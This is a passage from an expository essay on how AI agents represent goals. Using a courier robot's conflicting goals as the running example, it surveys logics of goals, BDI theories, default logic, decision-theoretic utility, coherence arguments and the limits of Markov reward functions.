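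A satisfiability solver can use a rule in any direction, so it can make a conditional goal true by making its condition false. Suppose a courier robot's goal is "if the customer is at home at noon, the robot hands over the parcel", and the robot can phone the customer. The solver could return a plan in which the robot calls at half past eleven and asks the customer to come to the depot. The customer is then out at noon, so the goal is true even if the robot never hands over the parcel. Agents with the same goal sentence can therefore differ in whether they exploit this loophole, depending on how they search.

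One could require every agent to use if-then goals only from condition to conclusion, acting once the condition is true. *Computational Logic Foundations of KGP Agents* (Kakas, Mancarella and colleagues, 2008) takes a similar approach, with a separate component that generates new goals in reaction to observed changes. But this restriction also excludes prevention that the designer would welcome. A caretaker robot restricted in this way, with only the rule "if there is a fire, call the fire brigade", has no reason to clear away oily rags. The designer usually prefers some ways of keeping an implication true over others, but a plain implication doesn't express that preference.

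Kowalski's goal also leaves the timing open. His version with explicit times requires that if the fox becomes hungry at T₁, she eats at some T₂ no earlier than T₁. She can therefore keep putting off her meal without ever definitely failing. One could add a limit of 24 hours, but Kowalski thinks the exact limit would be hard to set. He suggests leaving the timing to the agent's decision-making component, which can weigh this goal against the agent's other goals.

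### The three statements that cannot all be true

The courier's goals D and Q conflict with its correct belief F, that the only open route runs past the school. If it used all three as axioms, it could prove the statement R, that it will drive into the river:

1. D (goal, used as an axiom)
2. Q (goal, used as an axiom)
3. D ∧ Q (from 1 and 2)
4. F (belief)
5. F → ¬(D ∧ Q) (from the meaning of F)
6. ¬(D ∧ Q) (from 4 and 5)
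7. (D ∧ Q) ∨ R (from 3, since "A or B" follows from A)
8. R (from 6 and 7)

The same steps would prove ¬R, or any other statement put in R's place.

The methods in this section don't lead to the river. In Green's method, the robot has to prove that it can reach a state in which it has delivered the parcel by noon without passing the school, and if the axioms are true, there is no such proof. Kowalski and Sadri's agent finds that every candidate plan conflicts with one of its constraints, and eliminates them all. A satisfiability solver receives the same inconsistent list as in the derivation above, but it looks for a model rather than for consequences, so it finds nothing. Some solvers can also prove that no model exists, at least for plans up to a given length. Walksat can't, because it just keeps making random changes until its time runs out.

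A robot without a plan stays at the depot, which happens to satisfy Q, but it hasn't chosen Q over D. If it were parked across the school's fire exit and also had the goal of clearing the exit, it would still find no plan that satisfies all its goals, so it would stay there even though it could easily move.

The robot could restore consistency by dropping any one of the three statements. Dropping F would be wishful thinking, because the robot would then plan a route along a closed street, but a solver that doesn't distinguish goals from beliefs could still do it. Marking F as a belief rules this out, so the robot has to drop either D or Q.

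Nothing in either sentence ranks it above the other. In Kowalski's design, the agent's decision-making component balances urgency, utility and probability. In the design by Kakas and colleagues, a component decides between goals using rules with priorities. Other researchers use logics that tolerate conflicting goals, or give each goal a number. In each case, the designer has to supply something that D and Q don't contain.

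## The view that goals need a logic of their own

If a courier robot delivers a parcel by noon, then it's true that the robot delivers the parcel by noon or drives into the river, because "A or B" follows from A. It's less clear that a robot with the goal of delivering the parcel also has the goal of delivering it or driving into the river. If it doesn't, then goals and facts differ in which inferences they allow, as well as in how the agent uses them. Philosophers first encountered this problem with commands.

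### Posting the letter

In the late 1930s the Danish philosopher Jørgen Jørgensen described what people now call Jørgensen's dilemma. In a valid argument, the conclusion is true whenever the premises are. Commands are neither true nor false, so it seems they can't be premises or conclusions. Yet nothing is obviously wrong with the argument "Keep your promises; this is one of your promises; so keep this promise."

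One possible solution is to reason about whether commands are obeyed. "You keep this promise" is true or false, so we could say that one command follows from another if obeying the second guarantees obeying the first. In 1941 the Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross pointed out that "post the letter or burn it" would then follow from "post the letter", since anyone who posts the letter obeys both commands. But one could also obey the derived command by burning the letter.

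A defender can reply that the original command still stands, and that burning the letter disobeys it. That seems right, but it means a derived command can't guide anyone by itself. A mathematician can keep using a theorem after forgetting its proof, but the recipient of "post it or burn it" has to remember the original command. The same puzzle arises for intentional actions. *The Logic of Deliberate Action* asks whether someone who intentionally gives a friend a book has intentionally given the friend a book or a record.

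In 1966 the philosopher Anthony Kenny proposed a logic that runs in the opposite direction. He called it the logic of satisfactoriness. A plan is satisfactory relative to some goals if carrying it out guarantees that they are all met, so one reasons from a goal to something that would suffice for it. For the courier's goal D, that the parcel is delivered by noon, this might go:

- *Goal:* D.
- *Belief:* if the robot drives down Mill Street at eleven, then D.
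- *Conclusion:* let the robot drive down Mill Street at eleven.

This would be a fallacy as a deduction about facts, because the parcel could also reach the customer by another street. It is a fine way to find a plan, though, and Kowalski's fox reasoned in the same direction when she went from wanting the cheese to praising the crow. Ross's inference fails in Kenny's logic because posting or burning the letter doesn't guarantee posting it. The reverse inference is valid because posting the letter achieves the goal of posting or burning it.

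Kenny's conclusions depend on which goals one has considered. If the robot also has the goal Q of not driving past the school, and Mill Street runs past the school, then driving down Mill Street is no longer satisfactory. His logic also accepts plans that do more than the goal requires. Driving down Mill Street, delivering the parcel and then driving into the river is still enough for D. So is delivering the parcel and not delivering it, since a contradiction implies everything. Anyone using this logic therefore has to check that a plan is possible, much as anyone using deduction has to check that the axioms are consistent.

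### Goals as chosen worlds

Researchers in artificial intelligence have mostly reasoned with the statement GOAL(D), which means that the agent has the goal D, instead of D itself. GOAL(D) is true or false, so Jørgensen's dilemma doesn't arise. It also doesn't imply D, so a robot with GOAL(D) among its axioms can't conclude that the parcel will arrive, as it could if D were an axiom.

But GOAL(D) has the direction of fit of a belief. If a robot stored this sentence but was not set up to bring about deliveries, the sentence would be false, and correcting the robot's records would mean deleting it. As an axiom, GOAL(D) describes a goal but does not give the robot one. A logic of such statements can still be used to work out which goals an agent has, given its other goals and its beliefs.

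The usual method uses possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could go. An agent believes a statement if it is true in every world that the agent considers possible. Cohen and Levesque (1990) built a theory of intention this way in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, defining a goal as whatever is true in all the worlds the agent chooses. Rao and Georgeff (1991) explain in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* that each world in that theory is a single history, and that the agent may choose only among worlds it considers possible. This restriction keeps the agent realistic but turns expected side effects into goals.

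The standard example is a patient who wants the dentist to fill her tooth and believes that this always hurts. She considers three kinds of history possible:

- The dentist fills the tooth, and she feels pain.
- The dentist doesn't fill it, and she feels pain from the toothache.
- The dentist doesn't fill it, and she feels no pain.

Since she wants the filling, she chooses only histories of the kind in which the dentist fills the tooth. She feels pain in all of these, so pain is one of her goals. With f for the filling and p for the pain, the derivation is:

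1. GOAL(f)
2. BEL(f → p), meaning that she believes that if f, then p
3. GOAL(f → p), because every chosen world is one that she considers possible
4. GOAL(p), from 1 and 3

The third step relies on the rule BEL(φ) → GOAL(φ), which holds for any statement φ. A patient who is certain that the sun will rise tomorrow therefore also has the sunrise as a goal.

Cohen and Levesque tried to keep such consequences out of the agent's intentions, if not out of its goals. They define intention through commitment, meaning the conditions under which an agent may drop a goal. If the patient hears of a painless method, she will stop choosing worlds with pain but still choose the filling, so she was never committed to the pain. Rao and Georgeff object that this helps only if she stops believing at some point that fillings hurt. If she always believes it, the theory doesn't distinguish the pain from the filling.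 This objection is serious, because a lifelong belief that fillings hurt doesn't make anyone want the pain.

### Wanting the filling without the pain

Rao and Georgeff represent a possible world as a tree instead of a single history. The branches are the courses of action open to the agent, and an agent that is unsure what the world is like considers several trees possible. Removing some branches from a tree and changing nothing else gives what they call a *sub-world*. Their logic relates beliefs, desires (or goals, which they treat as consistent desires that the agent has chosen) and intentions, the three attitudes that BDI stands for.

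- For every tree that the agent believes possible, at least one of its goal trees is a sub-world of that tree.
- For every goal tree, at least one of its intention trees is a sub-world of that goal tree.

A tree that the patient believes possible might have one branch that leads to the dentist and another on which she stays at home. Her goal tree keeps the branch to the dentist. If her goals require that some outcome is open to her, she must believe that it is, although she needn't believe that she will reach it. Rao and Georgeff therefore infer beliefs about options from goals, whereas Cohen and Levesque infer goals from beliefs.

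The patient can have the filling as a goal without the pain because she may have extra goal trees that aren't sub-worlds of anything she believes possible. In one of these, the filling is painless. A goal has to hold in all the goal trees, so the filling is still a goal but the pain isn't. Cutting branches alone wouldn't remove the pain from her goals, because the filling still hurts on every branch that is left. She considers a painless filling impossible, but it would satisfy her, and the extra tree can be read as representing what would satisfy her.

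Rao and Georgeff themselves identified a drawback of this solution. The philosopher Michael Bratman held that it is irrational to intend something while believing that one won't do it, but not irrational to intend it without believing that one will. He called this the asymmetry thesis. In a second paper, *Asymmetry Thesis and Side-Effect Problems in Linear-Time and Branching-Time Intention Logics* (1991), Rao and Georgeff concluded that their logic solved all the side-effect problems but captured only a weak form of the thesis. Cohen and Levesque's earlier theory had captured some aspects of the thesis faithfully but had not solved all the problems.

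Ross's problem also remains in Rao and Georgeff's logic, where anything that follows from an agent's goals alone is another goal. If the agent posts the letter in every goal tree, then she posts it or burns it in every goal tree, so posting it or burning it is also a goal. Every logical truth is a goal too, because it holds in every goal tree.

The courier robot also cannot have both its goals, to deliver (D) and to avoid the school (Q), once it believes F, that the only open route runs past the school. If it had both goals, every branch of every goal tree would satisfy both D and Q. At least one of those trees is a sub-world of a tree that the robot believes possible, so the robot would have to believe that some branch satisfies both, which F rules out. The robot could have the weaker goals of *being able* to deliver and *being able* to avoid the school, since one tree can contain a branch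 for each. But a robot that only wanted to be able to deliver could meet that goal while waiting at the depot all morning, without delivering anything.

The logic also has an axiom that if an agent intends to do a basic action now, it does so, or at least tries to. Like GOAL(D), this axiom only describes an agent, so adding it to a robot's memory wouldn't make the robot move.

### Means and side effects

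The patient's belief about pain has the same form as a belief of the courier's:

- If the dentist fills the tooth, the patient feels pain.
- If the robot delivers the parcel by noon, it leaves the depot.

Under Rao and Georgeff's logic, the agent doesn't have to adopt the second half of either sentence as a goal. This is what we want for the patient. But a robot that wants to deliver the parcel presumably ought to aim at leaving the depot, because leaving is a necessary means of delivering it. The patient's pain, by contrast, does nothing to fill the tooth. A plain "if … then" doesn't express this difference, so a logic that blocks all inferences of this form also blocks the useful ones.

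A planner can still use these beliefs. Rao and Georgeff note that the patient can decide to take a strong painkiller with her, even though the pain is not among her goals. Similarly, a program that looks for ways to deliver the parcel will find that they all begin with leaving the depot, without deriving one goal from another.

Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2015), in *The Rationale behind the Concept of Goal*, take the opposite view of the dentist example. They think someone who knows that pain is a necessary part of getting better does intend to suffer some pain. Their logic lets a designer turn beliefs into rules for deriving goals. In one example, a man's parents are celebrating their anniversary in Rome in August. He dislikes Italy in August, but his goal of going to Rome gives him the goal of going to Italy.

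This is convincing for Italy, because going to Rome is a way of going to Italy. It is less convincing for the pain, since a patient whose filling turned out to be painless would hardly think that part of her plan had failed. Whether a goal extends to what the agent believes it will involve seems to depend on what the belief is about.

### Reading goals off a list

A programming language called GOAL avoids possible worlds altogether. In the version that de Boer, Hindriks and colleagues, in *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, describe, an agent keeps a set of beliefs and a set of goals, both made up of ordinary sentences. The beliefs must be consistent. The set of goals must satisfy three conditions:

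- The agent's beliefs don't imply any of its goals, so it has no goal that it thinks it has already achieved.
- No goal is a contradiction by itself.
- If a goal logically implies another sentence, and that sentence meets the two conditions above, then it is a goal too.

B(p), the statement that the agent believes p, is true if the agent's beliefs imply p. G(p), the statement that the agent has the goal p, is true if and only if p is in its set of goals. So a belief can follow from all the agent's beliefs taken together, while a goal can follow only from one other goal.

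De Boer and colleagues prove a lemma about what one can't infer in this logic:

- G(p → q) and G(p) do not imply G(q).
- G(p ∧ (p → q)) does not imply G(q), because the agent might already believe q.
- G(p) and G(q) do not imply G(p ∧ q).

The lemma also shows that if p and q are logically equivalent, then G(p) is true exactly when G(q) is. An agent's goals therefore don't depend on how the programmer worded them.

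Suppose the courier believes F and its goals are D, Q and whatever follows from each of them separately. G(D) and G(Q) are both true, but G(D ∧ Q) is false because D ∧ Q doesn't follow from D alone or from Q alone. The courier believes that it can't achieve both goals, but no contradiction arises, and there is no proof that it will drive into the river.

The separation protects the robot only if the programmer respects it. D ∧ Q isn't a contradiction by itself, and the robot's beliefs don't imply it. A programmer could therefore add D ∧ Q directly to the set of goals, and the robot would have a goal it believes is impossible, which Rao and Georgeff's logic doesn't allow.

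The third condition also reintroduces Ross's problem. D implies "D, or the robot drives into the river", so that disjunction is also a goal unless the robot already believes it. The damage is limited, because D would remain an unachieved goal if the robot drove into the river. But a careless rule for picking the easiest way to achieve any one of the robot's goals could cause harm.

De Boer and colleagues justify conflicting goals by pointing out that an agent can achieve them at different times. An agent may have the goal of being at home and the goal of being at the movies, and go to one after the other. *Goals in Agent Systems* (van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff, 2008) makes the timing explicit by writing ◇p for "p is true at some time" and □p for "p is true at all times". The two goals can then be written as ◇home ∧ ◇movies, which an agent can satisfy even though it can't be in both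 places at once.

The courier's conflict is different. D has a deadline, and Q covers the whole morning: □(the robot is not driving past the school). Given F, no morning satisfies both, so the robot can't pursue them in turn. Q also has to cover the whole morning to remain a goal. If it concerned only the present moment, the robot would believe at the depot that Q was already true, and GOAL would remove it.

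### Goals that could have been combined

Blocking the step from G(p) and G(q) to G(p ∧ q) also blocks harmless combinations. Let C be the goal that the robot's battery is at least half full at noon, and suppose the programmer has written a rule that starts a plan to deliver the parcel by an energy-saving route if G(D ∧ C) is true. D and C don't conflict, but in GOAL the rule never applies unless someone lists D ∧ C as a separate goal.

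*Cognitive Agent Programming* (van Riemsdijk, 2006) proposes a less restrictive definition, under which p is a goal if it follows from some consistent subset of the listed goals. If the list is D, C and not-D, then D ∧ C follows from the subset {D, C}, so the energy-saving plan can start. Not-D is also a goal, but D ∧ not-D isn't, because no consistent subset implies it.

This works when goals directly contradict each other, but D and Q conflict only in combination with F, and van Riemsdijk's definition excludes beliefs from the consistency test. The set containing D and Q therefore counts as consistent, so D ∧ Q is a goal. An engineer could fix this by including F in the test, and the robot would then combine D with C but not with Q.

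### Two sets of goals

Another way to handle conflict is default logic, which Raymond Reiter introduced in 1980 for reasoning with rules of thumb. A default has the form "if you have proved p, and it is consistent to assume q, then conclude r". Applying defaults until no more of them apply gives a set of conclusions called an *extension*. Sometimes the result depends on which default comes first, so that a theory has several extensions. For the courier, the facts could be F and F → ¬(D ∧ Q), together with two defaults:

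- If it is consistent to assume D, conclude D.
- If it is consistent to assume Q, conclude Q.

If the robot first concludes D, the facts imply ¬Q, so the default for Q no longer applies. If it first concludes Q, the facts imply ¬D. This gives two consistent extensions, one with D and one with Q, and neither contains a proof that the robot will drive into the river unless the facts imply it.

These extensions aren't quite sets of goals, because both contain F, and having the other streets closed isn't one of the robot's goals. This is the sunrise problem again. Van Riemsdijk avoids it by leaving facts out of the default theory and using beliefs only to decide which rules are active. In her example, one rule gives an agent the goal of taking the bus if it believes it is raining, and another gives it the goal of *not* taking the bus if it wants to be on time. When both conditions hold, the agent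 gets two sets of goals, one that includes taking the bus and one that includes not taking it.

The price is that F no longer makes D and Q conflict automatically. The engineer has to build the conflict into the rules:

- If the robot believes F and does not have the goal Q, it adopts D.
- If the robot believes F and does not have the goal D, it adopts Q.

This again yields one set with D and one with Q, but someone had to foresee the road closure.

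In *Using Dynamic Logic Programming to Obtain Agents with Declarative Goals*, Nigam and Leite obtain alternative sets in a similar way from a logic program, and count something as a goal if it belongs to at least one of them. They don't allow the goal that something is not provable. A student whose goal was for "I failed the exam" not to be provable from their beliefs could achieve it without studying, by never looking up the mark.

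An agent with two sets of goals still has to choose which to act on. In both van Riemsdijk's design and Nigam and Leite's, an agent takes on a new intention only if it is consistent with those it already has. If the check takes F into account, a courier that commits to either D or Q can't then commit to the other. The choice between an on-time delivery and the children's safety could therefore depend on which rule the program happened to run first.

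Whether D and Q are still goals before the robot has chosen is partly a matter of terminology, but the robot needs some basis for choosing either way. Rao and Georgeff allow desires, but not goals, to conflict, and van Riemsdijk acknowledges that one could call her theory a theory of desires.

### Ranked outcomes

Governatori and colleagues provide one by building preferences into the rules. In their main example, Alice is deciding what to do on Saturday:

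saturday ⇒ visit John ⊙ visit parents ⊙ watch a movie

The symbol ⊙ means roughly "or, failing that". Every outcome in this chain is a desire, and the best one that no stronger rule overrides is a goal. An intention must also fit Alice's beliefs. If she believes that John is away, visiting him is still her goal, but she intends to visit her parents. Finally, a *social intention* must not break any norm. If John is at home serving a sentence that forbids visitors, Alice's social intention is to visit her parents too.

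Rules can conflict, and the designer can rank them. Two rules for the courier might be:

- *Order:* drive past the school to deliver by noon ⊙ deliver in the evening.
- *School day:* don't drive past the school ⊙ drive past it at walking pace.

If the school-day rule ranks higher, the robot's goals are to avoid the school and to deliver in the evening. If the order ranks higher, its goals are to drive past the school and to keep to walking pace. In both cases, the robot still adopts the second-best outcome of the lower-ranked rule. Governatori and colleagues also prove that the time needed to compute an agent's attitudes grows only in proportion to the size of the theory, so the method could handle long lists of rules.

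Without a ranking, the logic leaves the conflict unresolved. Governatori and colleagues say that an agent with no way to decide between two such rules derives no preferred outcome from either. Taken literally, this means that the robot doesn't aim to deliver in the evening, although nothing conflicts with an evening delivery. This is safer than concluding that it should drive into the river, but the parcel still isn't delivered.

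The ranking is part of the theory from the start, along with the facts and the rules, so it is underived, like an axiom. But the robot's goals are conclusions it draws from all three, and a new fact can overturn them.

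## The view that goals are preferences, and how it compares with goals written in logic

Suppose the courier robot sets out late, so it may miss the noon deadline even if it drives past the school. If a ranked list of rules puts delivery first, the robot drives past the school even for a one-in-a-thousand chance of arriving in time. If the list puts the school first, the robot stays at the depot even when driving past the school would certainly get it there in time. Most designers would probably want something in between, but a ranking doesn't specify how likely the robot must be to arrive in time before it should drive past the school.

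Decision theory, which studies choices between actions with uncertain results, treats goals as preferences and uses numbers for their strength.

### The courier's numbers

Let D, delivering the parcel by noon, be worth 10, and let driving past the school, which breaks Q, cost 4. The four possible outcomes then have these values:

| | Robot avoids the school | Robot drives past the school |
|---|---|---|
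| Parcel delivered by noon | 10 | 6 |
| Parcel not delivered by noon | 0 | −4 |

The only open route runs past the school (F), so the robot can't get the outcome worth 10. If its chance of arriving in time is p, going has an expected value of 6p − 4(1 − p), or 10p − 4. Staying at the depot is worth 0, so the robot goes only if p is greater than 0.4. For example, going has an expected value of 3 if p is 0.7 and −1 if p is 0.3.

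The robot keeps both goals whatever it decides. When it drives past the school, it still counts the 4 as a loss, and if another equally fast street opened, it would take that street instead.

### Four axioms and a theorem

A designer could make these numbers up, but they can also be derived from an agent's preferences, as John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) states their theorem with four axioms about lotteries, which give each possible outcome a probability. L ≻ M means that the agent prefers lottery L to lottery M, and L ≽ M means that it likes L at least as much as M.

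- *Completeness:* for any two lotteries, L ≽ M or M ≽ L, or both.
- *Transitivity:* if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
- *Continuity:* if L ≻ M ≻ N, then some mixture of L and N with a non-zero chance of N is still better than M, and some mixture with a non-zero chance of L is still worse than M.
- *Independence:* mixing L and M with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which of them the agent prefers.

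As an example of independence, suppose the robot prefers Mill Street to High Street, and the depot then announces that it will toss a coin and cancel the trip if the coin lands heads. The robot should still prefer Mill Street, because the toss affects both plans equally.

According to the theorem, if an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a utility function u such that L ≽ M exactly when the expected value of u is at least as high for L as for M.

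One can find u by asking how much risk the agent would accept. The best outcome has a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between getting that outcome for certain and taking a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. Completeness and continuity help guarantee that p exists. Independence then lets one replace each outcome in a lottery with its matching gamble, which reduces every lottery to a single chance of the best outcome, and transitivity keeps the comparisons consistent.

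For the courier, the best outcome is delivering without passing the school, and the worst is passing the school without delivering. Staying at the depot has a utility of 2/7, since it is worth 0, the same as a gamble with a 2/7 chance of the best outcome and a 5/7 chance of the worst (10 × 2/7 − 4 × 5/7 = 0). Delivering by way of the school has a utility of 5/7.

These numbers look different from those in the table but lead to the same choices. Going has an expected utility of 5p/7, which exceeds 2/7 when p is above 0.4. In general, the theorem fixes u only up to replacing it by au + b, where a is positive, so it makes no sense to ask whether a utility of 10 is large. The choice here depends on the ratio between two changes in utility, since passing the school lowers utility by four tenths of the amount that delivery adds.

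### What the axioms leave open

The theorem's axioms restrict only the form of a rational agent's preferences, not what the agent wants. Like the axioms about "comes before", they have many very different models.

Suppose we reverse every one of the courier's preferences. The reversed robot would rather drive past the school than avoid it, and would rather lose a parcel than deliver it. Its preferences are still complete, transitive, continuous and independent, and its utility function is −u. A designer therefore can't derive D or Q from the axioms, or use the axioms to show that the reversed robot is irrational.

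The axioms also don't require the agent to contain a utility function. A robot with the single rule "go if the chance of arriving in time exceeds 0.4" would make the same choice as one that calculates expected values. For an agent like this, unlike a Gödel machine, u is a description of its preferences by someone else. (Utility isn't the only format for preferences either, since Levine shows that one can also write them as a probability distribution over what the agent observes.)

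### An absolute priority for the school

Some designers might say that no delivery is worth endangering a child. They could give Q *absolute priority*, so that the robot always picks the action with the lowest chance of passing the school and considers delivery only to break ties. This breaks the continuity axiom. Consider three outcomes:

- L: the robot delivers the parcel without passing the school.
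- M: the robot stays at the depot.
- N: the robot delivers the parcel by driving past the school.

The robot prefers L to M and M to N. Continuity therefore requires it to prefer some mixture of L and N to M, where the chance of N is not zero. But every such mixture carries some risk of passing the school, and M carries none, so the robot prefers M even if the chance of N is one in a billion.

No utility function can represent this. If q is the chance of N, the mixture's expected utility is (1 − q)u(L) + q·u(N), which approaches u(L) as q shrinks. Since u(L) is greater than u(M), the mixture must be better than M when q is small enough.

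A huge penalty is close to absolute priority but not the same. Suppose a trip is sure to deliver the parcel, which adds 10 points, and has a chance q of being diverted past the school, which subtracts 1,000,000. The trip's expected score is 10 − 1,000,000q, so the robot accepts any risk below one in 100,000.

One could conclude that the continuity axiom is too strict. In 1954 Melvin Hausner showed that agents satisfying the other three axioms can be described by giving each outcome a list of numbers instead of a single number. The agent compares lists like words in a dictionary, looking at a later number only if the earlier ones are equal.

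But under an absolute priority, a robot that accounts for small risks would hardly ever consider the parcel. Whenever it leaves the depot, there is a tiny chance that it will break down and that a tow truck will take it past the school. The parcel would matter only when two plans had exactly the same chance of passing the school, which hardly ever happens. The planners that enforced Q as a strict condition avoided this problem only because they treated their maps as certain.

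### Preferences, other things being equal

In *Preferential Semantics for Goals* (1991), Michael Wellman and Jon Doyle connected the logical approach with the view that goals are preferences. They thought goals alone were not enough for choosing actions, but that planners can compute with goals more easily than with utilities. They proposed that p is a goal if the agent prefers p to not-p, other things being equal.

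In the courier's table, D is a goal because delivering is better whether the robot avoids the school (10 against 0) or passes it (6 against −4). Q is a goal because avoiding the school is better whether the robot delivers (10 against 6) or doesn't (0 against −4). These comparisons don't settle whether delivering by way of the school (6) is better than staying at the depot (0), because those outcomes differ in both delivery and avoidance, so other things aren't equal. The robot faces this choice once it learns F.

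D and Q don't contradict each other on this definition, even given F. Together they give a partial ranking of outcomes, and the numbers determine the rest of the ranking. If the penalty for passing the school were 50 instead of 4, D and Q would still both be goals, but staying at the depot would be better than any trip past the school.

The definition also blocks two inferences that caused trouble for logics of goals. D implies "D, or the robot drives into the river", but that disjunction needn't be a goal. The robot could make it true by driving into the river without delivering anything, and it prefers doing neither. The dental patient doesn't have pain as a goal, since she would prefer the same filling without it. She can compare the two outcomes even though she believes a painless filling is impossible.

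Taken strictly, "other things being equal" allows no exceptions. If the robot would rather not deliver in even one situation, say because the parcel is leaking acid, then D isn't a goal. The designer has to list such exceptions or restrict the situations under consideration.

She also has to decide which things to hold equal. Yudkowsky's agent gives its sister penicillin only so that she will live. If we hold the sister's survival fixed, the agent doesn't prefer giving the drug, so giving it isn't a goal. If we let her survival vary with the treatment, the agent does prefer giving it, so giving it is a goal. Holding the effects fixed seems to pick out final goals, while letting them vary includes instrumental goals too.

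Mehdi Dastani, Joris Hulstijn and Leendert van der Torre made a broader comparison in *How to Decide What to Do?* (2005). They found that decision theory and belief-desire-intention models have similar parts. Decision theory represents information as probabilities and motivation as utilities, while belief-desire-intention models represent information as beliefs and motivation as desires and goals. Both also describe a set of alternatives, but they differ in how they reach a decision. Decision theory uses a rule that selects the best alternative, while belief-desire-intention models use relations among attitudes such as beliefs and desires. These relations define a type of agent and limit how it deliberates.

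Rao and Georgeff's condition linking goal trees to belief trees is a relation of this kind. It excludes goals that the courier believes impossible, but it doesn't help the courier choose between D and Q. Maximizing expected utility settles that choice, but the rule doesn't specify when to stop deliberating. A robot could follow it and still recalculate its route at every corner, unless it was also committed to an intention.

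### Paying to go round in a circle

The theorem applies only to agents that satisfy the axioms. The usual argument for satisfying them is that an agent that doesn't will lose things it values. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) illustrates this with someone who prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, and a quince to an apple. Suppose she has an apple and will pay a cent to swap any fruit for one she prefers. She swaps the apple for a quince, the quince for a pear, and the pear for an apple. She now has the apple she started with and is three cents poorer, and she could have spent that money on more fruit, which she wants.

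Levine suggests that competition may therefore select for agents that we can describe well as maximizing some objective, even if nobody designed them that way. AI Impacts is more cautious about how strong this pressure is. For an agent to change its own preferences, several things would have to be true:

- It can detect the inconsistency.
- It has a realistic chance of losing enough to make this a priority.
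- It treats the loss as a reason to change, and doesn't conclude that losing money must be fine because each trade was good.
- It is able to alter its preferences.

The fruit trader loses nothing from her circular preferences if nobody ever offers her a full round of swaps. How far real systems satisfy the axioms has to be measured, and researchers have begun to do this for language models.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a different objection, that any behaviour maximizes some utility function, for example one that gives 1 to the history that occurred and 0 to every other. A robot that lies on the ground twitching is coherent if it values that exact sequence of twitches. The fruit trader is coherent too if she values making those three swaps. So the argument rules out no behaviour unless we first restrict what the preferences can be about, for example to fruit and money.

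This seems correct as a point of logic. AI Impacts replies that agents probably start with ordinary preferences and become more consistent versions of themselves. For example, a creature that is inconsistent about whether a red ball is worth ten blue balls or fifteen will more likely settle on twelve than start wanting to ride a dolphin. Also, an agent that sometimes works for something and sometimes against it wastes effort, so a more coherent agent would usually look more goal-directed. These are plausible guesses about how agents change, but they don't follow from the theorem.

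A related problem arises when someone tries to infer an agent's preferences from its behaviour. As Levine points out, the same behaviour fits many combinations of goals and beliefs about the world. Suppose the courier starts making trips when its real chance of arriving in time rises above 0.4. It may estimate its chances correctly and count the school as four tenths as important as delivery. But it would behave the same way if it thought its chances were twice as high as they are and counted the school as eight tenths as important.

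If we already know an agent's goal, we can recover more from its behavior. Levine describes a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt about agents with a known utility function that do nearly as well as possible across many altered versions of their environment. From the points at which such an agent switches actions, we can derive an approximate causal model of the parts of the environment that affect its utility. In a 2025 follow-up, Richens and colleagues studied agents that can achieve a wide range of goals with many steps. We can estimate the probabilities of events in the environment from such an agent's policy, and for goals made of n chained sub-goals, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. These results concern what we can infer from an agent's choices and do not establish whether it stores such a model internally.

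### Agents that cannot compare

The fruit trader's preferences are circular, so her losses support transitivity. They don't show that an agent must be able to compare every pair of options, a requirement known as completeness. In 1962 the economist Robert Aumann called completeness perhaps the most questionable of the axioms.

Suppose the courier's designer can't say whether delivering by way of the school is better or worse than staying at the depot. If she thought the two were equally good, a slight improvement to one would make her prefer it. If she still can't choose after learning that the parcel would arrive five minutes earlier, then her preferences don't rank the two options at all, even as equals.

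Such preferences can still be represented by a set of utility functions. The agent prefers L to M only if every function gives L a higher expected utility. If one of the designer's functions subtracts 4 for passing the school and another subtracts 50, the first ranks a trip with a 0.9 chance of success above the alternative and the second ranks it below, so she has no preference either way.

One objection is that gaps can also lead to losses. The robot prefers the earlier delivery (A+) to the ordinary delivery (A) but can't compare either with staying at the depot (B). It has no preference against swapping A+ for B, or later swapping B for A, so it might make both swaps and end up with A, which it likes less than A+.

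Elliott Thornley, in *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023), answered that the agent can avoid this by never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. A robot that has given up A+ would then refuse to swap B for A. It loses nothing, and it still has no preference between A and B. This shows that avoiding such losses doesn't require complete preferences. But the robot has to remember what it turned down, and its choices depend on its past as well as its present options.

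In the same year, John Wentworth and David Lorell argued in *Why Not Subagents?* that an agent with such gaps often has reason to close them by committing in advance to how it will trade. For example, a courier might make many trips, some with urgent parcels past an empty playground and some with trivial parcels past a full one. If it decided each trip arbitrarily, it would sometimes refuse the first kind and accept the second. It could do better on both deliveries and safety by adopting a fixed exchange rate between them. This seems to me the better argument for completeness, but it concerns efficiency over many choices, and a designer who thinks that safety and deliveries have no common measure could still reject the exchange rate.

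### What a reward function cannot express

The theorem assigns numbers to whole outcomes, and an outcome can be everything that happens in a morning. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, designers usually assign numbers to single steps instead. A *Markov reward function* gives each step a number, called a reward, that depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. The agent tries to maximize the expected sum of these rewards. It usually *discounts* later rewards, multiplying the reward at step t by γᵗ, where γ is a number below 1.

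The reward hypothesis is that one can think of every goal as maximizing a sum of rewards. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) tested this for Markov reward functions and found some goals that none of them can express.

Their main counterexample has two states and two actions. Imagine a robot that visits a first ward and then a second, and leaves either cake or fruit at each. The hospital wants one of each but doesn't care which ward gets which. "Cake, fruit" and "fruit, cake" are acceptable, while "cake, cake" and "fruit, fruit" are not. Let c₁ and f₁ be the rewards for leaving cake and fruit at the first ward, and let c₂ and f₂ be those for the second. The four policies have these values:

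- *Cake, fruit:* c₁ + γf₂
- *Fruit, cake:* f₁ + γc₂
- *Cake, cake:* c₁ + γc₂
- *Fruit, fruit:* f₁ + γf₂

The values of the two acceptable policies add up to c₁ + f₁ + γ(c₂ + f₂), and so do the values of the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies were better than both unacceptable ones, their sum would be higher, so no choice of rewards can rank the policies this way. For example, rewarding cake at the first ward and fruit at the second makes "cake, fruit" the best policy but "fruit, cake" the worst.

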